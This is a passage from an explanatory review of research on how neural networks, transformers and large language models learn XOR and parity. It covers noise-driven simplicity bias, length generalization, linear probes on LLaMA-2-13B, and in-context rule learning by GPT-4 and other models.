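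Unusually, for parity and for majority with an odd number of features, the best way to guess the label from a noisy input is to apply the true rule to it. Flips change the parity only if they hit an odd number of relevant features. At a flip rate of 10%, the parity of four noisy features is right 70% of the time, and no other rule does better. Training a network to minimize its errors on noisy data therefore favors the true rule.

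Majority with an even number of features lacks this property. Peters and colleagues counted a tie as a yes, so with four relevant features the rule is "at least two". At a flip rate of 32%, 54% of inputs that show just one of the four features had at least two before the flips, so the best rule for noisy inputs is "at least one". That rule is wrong on a quarter of clean inputs. Transformers typically failed to learn the true rule here and did no better than LSTMs.

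Most rules are like this when the noise is strong. The researchers generated 3,200 random rules on five to seven of ten features, with flip rates of up to 30%. In every case, the best rule for noisy inputs had an average sensitivity no higher than the true rule's. They also derived a formula for random rules on many features, which shows that at a flip rate of 20%, a single flip changes the answer of the best rule for noisy inputs about 34% of the time, compared with 50% for the true rule. Transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, but they learned the true rule only when it was about as simple as the best rule for noisy inputs and about as accurate on them.

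This alone doesn't show a preference for simple rules, because any learner that minimizes its errors would drift towards the rule that fits the noisy data better. Peters and colleagues therefore searched for a "trap", a true rule that fits noisy data almost as well as a less sensitive one. They chose "three or four of these eight features are present", with six irrelevant features and a flip rate of 20%. By calculation, this rule is right on 62.0% of noisy inputs and has an average sensitivity of 3.5. The best rule for noisy inputs is "two, three or four", which is right on 62.4% of them and has an average sensitivity of 2.6.

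The two rules differ on only about 1,100 of the 10,000 training examples. The simpler rule fits about 39 more of these than the true rule does, a difference not much larger than chance variation, so the data gave little reason to prefer either. Transformers still moved towards the simpler rule. LSTMs also failed, but because they memorized the training examples.

The researchers then subtracted a multiple of the network's average sensitivity from the loss, so that training rewarded sensitive rules. (The paper's abstract calls this term a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite effect.) With the right multiple, transformers learned the true rule, which is good evidence that their preference for low sensitivity had caused the failure. However, the change worked only for a narrow range of multiples, and it didn't help transformers learn the majority of four features, where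 the wrong rule fits the noisy data much better.

Peters and colleagues studied only independent flips, and note that natural data may not contain enough noise for the best rule to change. They expect similar results if some features are noisier than others, but not necessarily if flips tend to occur together.

### Parity on longer inputs

A rule such as parity applies to inputs of any length, so a network that has learned it from short inputs should be able to apply it to long ones. Researchers test this *length generalization* either by making the test inputs longer or by keeping the length fixed and training only on inputs with few −1s.

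Abbe and colleagues analyzed the version in which inputs have a fixed length. Suppose the label is the product of three features, each +1 or −1, and every training input has at most one −1. The linear rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits these inputs, since it gives 1 when there is no −1 and −1 when there is one. With two −1s it gives −3, but the product is +1. In general, if training inputs have at most r −1s, some function of degree r or less fits them, and a network with a minimum-degree bias learns that function instead of parity. In an experiment with 15 features, as the researchers lowered the limit from ten −1s to six, a fully connected network put less weight on the full product and more on shorter products.

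For inputs longer than those in training, the most successful theory concerns transformers and a small programming language called C-RASP. Its programs can count the positions that meet a condition and compare weighted sums of these counts. They can compute majority in one line by checking whether more features are present than absent. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that no C-RASP program computes parity for inputs of every length, and that transformers' success on longer inputs matches whether C-RASP can express the task.

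Experiments on parity seemed to contradict this. If at most 2k features may be present, a program can check parity by listing the even numbers from 0 to 2k, so the theory predicts that transformers will cope with longer inputs. Yet experiments had found failures at moderate k. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain this by the length of the program. They proved that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in that length. The parity program grows in proportion to k, while a program for "more than k features are present" only has to store the number k, which takes about log k digits. The upper bound on the number of examples is therefore exponential in k for parity, but only a fixed power of k for counting.

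They trained a four-layer transformer for each limit and tested it on inputs two to three times as long as the longest training inputs.

| Most features allowed (2k) | Accuracy on the parity task |
|---|---|
| 4 | nearly 100% |
| 8 | 93.1% |
| 16 | 84.2% |
| 32 | 82.5% |
| 64 | 85.6% |
| 128 | 74.2% |

At the highest setting, transformers scored 98.4% on the counting task and 99.8% on a version of majority. This clear contrast doesn't confirm the explanation, because the exponential figure is an upper limit and the experiment didn't vary the number of examples. From k = 16 upwards, the transformers also no longer reached 100% on inputs of the training length, so part of the problem was learning the rule in the first place.

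The parity scores are hard to interpret. An input also counted as a "no" if it had more than 2k features present, and most long inputs with an odd count exceeded that limit. With a limit of 128, a rule that checked only the limit would score about 95% on the long inputs, and a rule that checked only parity would score 75%. The transformer's accuracy of 74.2% therefore does not show what it had learned.

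A larger model or more data may not solve the problem. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn length-generalizing transformers in general, and that even for a restricted class, training has to include inputs of exponential length. Writing out intermediate steps changes what a transformer has to compute, as when Hahn and Rofin's transformers wrote out a running parity. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) includes a C-RASP program that computes parity with a chain of thought.

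### When the preference helps and when it misleads

If Damper's three examples had come from OR, his networks would have been right about the missing row every time, and a learner that preferred XOR would have been wrong. No bias can be right about both rules. A preference for low degree or low sensitivity helps when the true rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, but misleads when the true rule depends on a combination of inputs that the network didn't need to learn to fit that data.

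The preference for simplicity can also protect a network from patterns that are both complicated and unreliable. The watermarks that Marty and colleagues added to handwritten digits were complicated, and they improved accuracy in training but could fail in a new setting. Because of this preference, networks relied on the digits' shape until the training set was large enough to make memorizing the watermarks worthwhile.

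Abbe and colleagues based a training method on this preference. They first trained a network on inputs with at most one −1, then at most two, and so on, so that each stage required only slightly longer products than the last. The network learned the parity of 30 features from fewer than 20,000 examples. Without the staged order, it failed even with 100,000.

The most reliable correction is to add training data from the missing region. In the XOR table, a single example with both features present and the label "no" rules out the linear rule. But with many irrelevant features, a network can memorize that example and keep the linear rule for everything else. The networks in Shah and colleagues' last experiment did much the same with about 5% of their training data.

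## Do large language models learn and represent XOR?

Almost every network in the earlier sections learned one small task from scratch. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and people then use it for tasks that nobody specified during training. The model may compute the XOR of two features while it processes a text, or it may have to work out an XOR rule from labelled examples in its prompt. There is little evidence about either case, and most of it comes from models released in 2023 and 2024.

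### Reading features from a model's activity

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and holds a list of numbers for each one that every layer updates. A *linear probe* is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict some feature of the text, while the model's weights stay fixed. The probe works like a single neuron, with a weight for each number and a threshold. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses probes to recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from the numbers for its final full stop.

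An accurate linear probe shows that a straight cut can separate the two values of a feature. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also trains small networks as probes, which can detect features whose values no straight cut separates. Neither kind of probe shows that the model uses the feature.

If a model stores two features along separate directions and nothing else, a linear probe can read each feature, their AND and their OR, but not their XOR. When all four combinations are equally common, the probe's accuracy on XOR is at most 75%, which it can reach by computing OR, since OR differs from XOR only when both features are present. A linear probe can do better only if the model's activity also has a component that depends on the combination of the two features.

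### Alice, Bob and the word "not"

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that language models often make the XOR of two features readable, even when they have no obvious use for it. The AI researcher Sam Marks thought this was very unlikely, and in January 2024 he ran tests to try to disprove it.

Marks used about 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", half of them negated with the word "not". He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He ran them through LLaMA-2-13B, a model Meta released in 2023, and took the 5,120 numbers that its 14th layer produced for the final full stop. He then trained probes on these numbers for 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%.

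Marks trained one linear probe to predict the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains *not*". The answer is yes for "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and for "Bob: The city of Chicago is not in the United States", and no if both features are present or both are absent. The probe could predict this combination even though it has no natural meaning. Another case combined whether a text contained "true" or "false" with whether it ended in "banana" or "shed". In every case Marks tried, probes predicted the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly.

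As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word starts as the same vector wherever it appears. But the probe for their XOR no longer beat the 75% accuracy that OR would give. The original result therefore depends on what the model learned, not just on the large number of directions available to a probe.

The effect may not be general. In a similar test using product reviews and a different model, another researcher found that probes for the two separate features were more than 90% accurate, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, other researchers' XOR probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer. These checks were quick and informal, as was much of the discussion that followed.

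### Useful computation or accident?

Shah's explanation was that models represent XORs because they are useful. If a model stores two features and their product, which is the XOR with its labels swapped, later layers can compute any of the 16 rules about the two features with a weighted sum. Early layers have no information about which rules later layers will need, so computing many combinations in advance might help.

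A model can't do this for every combination, though. Twenty features have 190 pairs, but 1,048,555 XORs of two or more features. A theorem by Jürgen Forster implies that making all the XORs of n features linearly readable takes about 2^(n/2) numbers. For 25 features that is 5,793, more than LLaMA-2-13B uses to represent each token. If models compute XORs because XORs are useful, they must compute only some of them, perhaps mostly pairs.

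The other explanation is that XOR becomes readable by accident, because a model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present. Suppose two attention heads both record feature 1 as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The second head also responds to feature 2, so when both features are present, it has less attention left for feature 1 and its output drops from 1 to 0.9. A third number records whether feature 2 is present.

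| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | First number (a) | Second number (b) | Third number (c) | −19a + 20b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The last column equals XOR in every row, and a linear probe can compute it because it is a weighted sum. The probe can do this even though nothing in this model computes XOR, because it magnifies the small difference between two records of the same feature.

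This only works if the model records a feature more than once. One researcher tested the idea by passing made-up features through ten random ReLU networks in a row. XOR was readable at the end if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not if it contained only one. Language models do store much of their information redundantly, but it is unclear whether they have enough redundancy to make XOR readable.

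A probe can also read XOR if the model has a reason to compute another combination of the same two features. For example, a model may well have a direction for "is Michael Jordan", which is the AND of "first name Michael" and "last name Jordan". Adding the two separate features and subtracting twice their AND gives XOR. A model is unlikely to have a direction for "Alice and *not*", but it may have many features that each correlate slightly with this combination, and a probe with 5,120 weights can add them up. Marks considered this the most likely explanation but was not satisfied with it, because weak and noisy signals should not add up to almost perfect accuracy.

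Researchers could test the two explanations by erasing the XOR from the model's activity. If later layers use it, the model's predictions should change. Marks's experiments show only that XOR is readable, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

### When a probe learns the wrong direction

Readable XORs could make probes unreliable, whatever makes the XORs readable. Suppose we train a probe to detect true statements, but none of the training statements contains "not". On these statements, the XOR of "true" and "contains 'not'" always equals "true", so the probe can use either. On statements that do contain "not", the XOR has the opposite value, so a probe that relied on it would give the wrong answer.

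The probe's answer then depends on the strength of the two signals, meaning how far each one moves the model's activity. If their directions are perpendicular, the largest-margin rule gives each direction a weight proportional to its signal's strength. Each signal therefore contributes its strength squared (weight times strength) to the score. The table shows the scores for a true statement when the truth signal has a strength of 1. A positive score means the probe answers "true".

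| Strength of the XOR signal | Score without "not" (as in training) | Score with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 | 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 |

With a weak XOR signal, the probe is still right but less confident. With equal signals its accuracy is at chance, and with a strong XOR signal it is always wrong. Its training accuracy is perfect in all three cases.

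In LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR signal seems fairly weak. Marks ranked directions by how much the model's activity varied along them. The first captured whether a statement contained "not" and the third whether it started with "Alice", but the XOR of these two features became visible only from about the sixth onwards. A truth probe he trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Probes trained on statements without "not" transferred less well to statements with it, but that could have other causes, such as ordinary correlations in the training data.

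This matters to researchers who hope to use probes to tell whether a model represents a statement as true or false. They can train the probe on statements with and without "not", so that the XOR no longer matches the label. But a model represents far more features than anyone could vary deliberately.

### Learning a rule from the prompt

*In-context learning* means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. The meta-learned models of human categories learned this way. Gradient descent trains the model beforehand but isn't used to learn the new rule, so the earlier results about slopes don't directly predict which rules a model can learn from a prompt.

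Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained small transformers on many prompts, each with labelled examples of a different rule. They tested the transformers on new prompts and compared them with two other methods given the same examples. One was a fully connected network trained on each prompt by gradient descent. The other, *nearest neighbour*, copies the label of the most similar example.

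| Kind of rule | Features | Inputs in the prompt | Transformer | Fully connected network | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of some features | 28 | 70 | 100% | 94% | 81% |
| OR of three ANDs | 28 | 100 | 95% | 91% | 80% |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 92% | 84% | 68% |
| Parity of 2 features | 10 | 140 | 54% | 100% | 82% |
| Parity of 3 features | 20 | 140 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| Parity of any number of features | 20 | 140 | 51% | 51% | 49% |

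The transformers beat the fully connected network on the first three kinds of rule but failed on all three kinds of parity. The 140 examples were more than enough to identify each kind of parity rule by Gaussian elimination. When two of ten features are relevant, for example, there are only 45 possible rules.

Nearest neighbour scores 82% on these XOR problems because the most similar example usually differs only in irrelevant features. Transformers can carry out this method, as Bhattamishra and colleagues showed by training one to do so with 100% accuracy in a separate task. But the transformers trained on XOR prompts did not learn even this partial solution.

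The transformers did learn sparse parity when each prompt, in both training and testing, began with a *teaching sequence*, a short set of examples that identifies the rule. For the XOR of two features, two examples can be enough. Each example has only one feature present and is labeled "odd", which shows that the feature is relevant. After a teaching sequence, the transformers classified every later input correctly. So they could apply a parity rule from the prompt, and their difficulty was in finding the relevant features from random examples.

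*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) reports that transformers can have trouble even with XOR rules they have trained on. In one experiment, transformers trained on XORs of two features out of ten, using half of the 1,024 possible inputs, and were tested on the same rules with the remaining inputs. Without written intermediate steps, they struggled as the number of rules grew.

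### Pretrained models and simple rules

Transformers trained only on Boolean prompts may be a poor guide to models trained on ordinary text, which contains explanations of logic and many kinds of puzzle. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld tested four pretrained models from 2024 in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*. Each prompt defined a made-up word, "bnik", through ten positive and ten negative examples. One example might state that Alice has 10 of 15 apples and therefore has "bnik" of the apples. The model then had to classify a new case.

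The researchers measured a concept's complexity by the number of operators in its shortest definition. "Less than 5" has one operator, while "more than 5 and less than 10" has three. As complexity rose from one operator to five, the average accuracy of Qwen2-72B fell from 90% to 74%, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 83% to 66%. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96 across the four models, though each figure comes from only five averages. The concepts combined numerical comparisons using AND and OR but not XOR, so the study can't show whether models find XOR harder than its short definition would suggest.

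A preference for simple rules also appears when two rules fit the prompt equally well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits". GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit. Deora and colleagues explain such choices by supposing that a model starts out giving equal probability to two families of rules, so each rule in the larger family gets a smaller share. With five bits, there are five rules that copy a bit and ten that take a majority of three, so each copying rule starts out twice as likely as each majority rule.

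But the first bit was also the best single predictor. It matched every label, while each bit in the majority would match about 75%. A model that simply selects the best single predictor would make the same choice. This explanation also gives no special reason to avoid XOR, because five bits have ten possible pairs and ten possible majorities of three.

### Classifying by XOR and describing it

The best direct evidence about XOR comes from Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*. They gave language models an experiment designed for people, in which the learner has to work out the rule for which objects are "wudsy". The objects vary in shape, colour and size, and the learner sees the correct labels after each set of one to five objects. Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on an object's own features, and three of those used XOR.

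GPT-4, a 2023 model, classified the last quarter of the objects with 98.7% accuracy on these 34 rules, compared with 93.2% for people. Even if all its mistakes were on the three XOR rules, it averaged about 85% on them. That is well above what a single feature can achieve. If the three shapes and three colours are equally common, knowing only whether an object is a circle lets you predict the XOR of "circle" and "blue" with 67% accuracy.

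Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule briefly before classifying each set. Its accuracy fell to 93.4%, and it ended with a correct rule in only 44% of cases. None of its final descriptions of the XOR rules was close to correct.

| True rule | GPT-4's final description | Labels the description fits |
|---|---|---|
| a circle or blue, but not both | a circle that is either large and green or medium and yellow | 71% |
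| both a circle and blue, or neither | neither medium and blue nor large and blue | 74% |
| both a circle and blue, or neither | green or a triangle | 53% |

The last two rules, "circle xor (not blue)" and "not (circle xor blue)", are logically equivalent. GPT-4 was given different objects for each and produced different wrong descriptions. Its descriptions mostly combined features with "and", "or" and "not". A statistical model of human learning recovered the right rule in all three cases, but its designers had given it the biconditional as a basic operator.

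GPT-4 could therefore classify by something close to XOR without being able to describe it. Having to state a short rule first may have led it to follow a wrong one, since 96.3% of its labels agreed with the rule it stated. People might do the same, but the original experiment has no usable record of the rules they had in mind.

Loo and colleagues also tuned a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to predict people's answers. It then accounted for 85% of the variation in people's answers to new lists of objects, compared with 58% when they tuned it on the correct answers. It did about as well on 20 rules left out of the tuning. But one of these was "circle xor (not blue)", and the tuning data included the same rule in its other wording, so this did not test the model on a new XOR rule.

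### Answers with and without written reasoning

Applying an XOR rule is a different task from discovering one, and it shows more clearly how written reasoning helps. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had to evaluate chains of logical operations. It was always right on chains with one XOR, but on chains with two it answered all 50 problems in a single token and got only 62% right. On longer chains it began to reason in writing, and its accuracy recovered. When the researchers replaced "XOR" with the made-up name "ZENT" and defined it identically, accuracy on chains of two was 82%. The familiar name may have led GPT-4o to answer too quickly, but with 50 problems per version, the size of the 20-point difference is uncertain.

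Writing out intermediate steps makes parity easy because each step combines only a few values. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for full parity when a transformer writes out these steps. But a model trained to use them can depend on them completely. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained with a chain of thought computed parity perfectly on inputs of 8 to 256 features, but their accuracy fell to between 49% and 51% when the researchers erased the chain. Of 18 other transformers trained without a chain but with more detailed feedback than just the final answer, 15 learned parity. A model can therefore fail without written reasoning because of how it was trained, even when its architecture can compute the answer directly.

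More recent models also infer rules that are too simple. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden transformation. They searched for short programs that would produce exactly the wrong answers given by people and by open-weight reasoning models, and found them for about half of each group's errors.

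For people, these programs were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones on one set of puzzles and 24% shorter on another. The search itself tends to shorten programs, but it shortened programs for correct answers by only 5% and 3%. About a fifth of the human errors that the programs reproduced came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The reasoning models showed the same tendencies, and the strength of these tendencies depended on reasoning effort. These puzzles have no direct equivalent of XOR, and a program for XOR can be very short, so a preference for short programs wouldn't explain difficulty with XOR.

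There seem to be no published measurements of how well the leading models of 2025 and 2026 learn XOR or parity from examples in a prompt. They should be able to do it when there are few features and they can reason in writing before answering. A model can check all 45 pairs of ten features one at a time, or write and run a program for Gaussian elimination, so it doesn't have to rely on averages. It is much less clear what these models can do when they have to answer immediately, which is the case most comparable to the small networks in the earlier sections.
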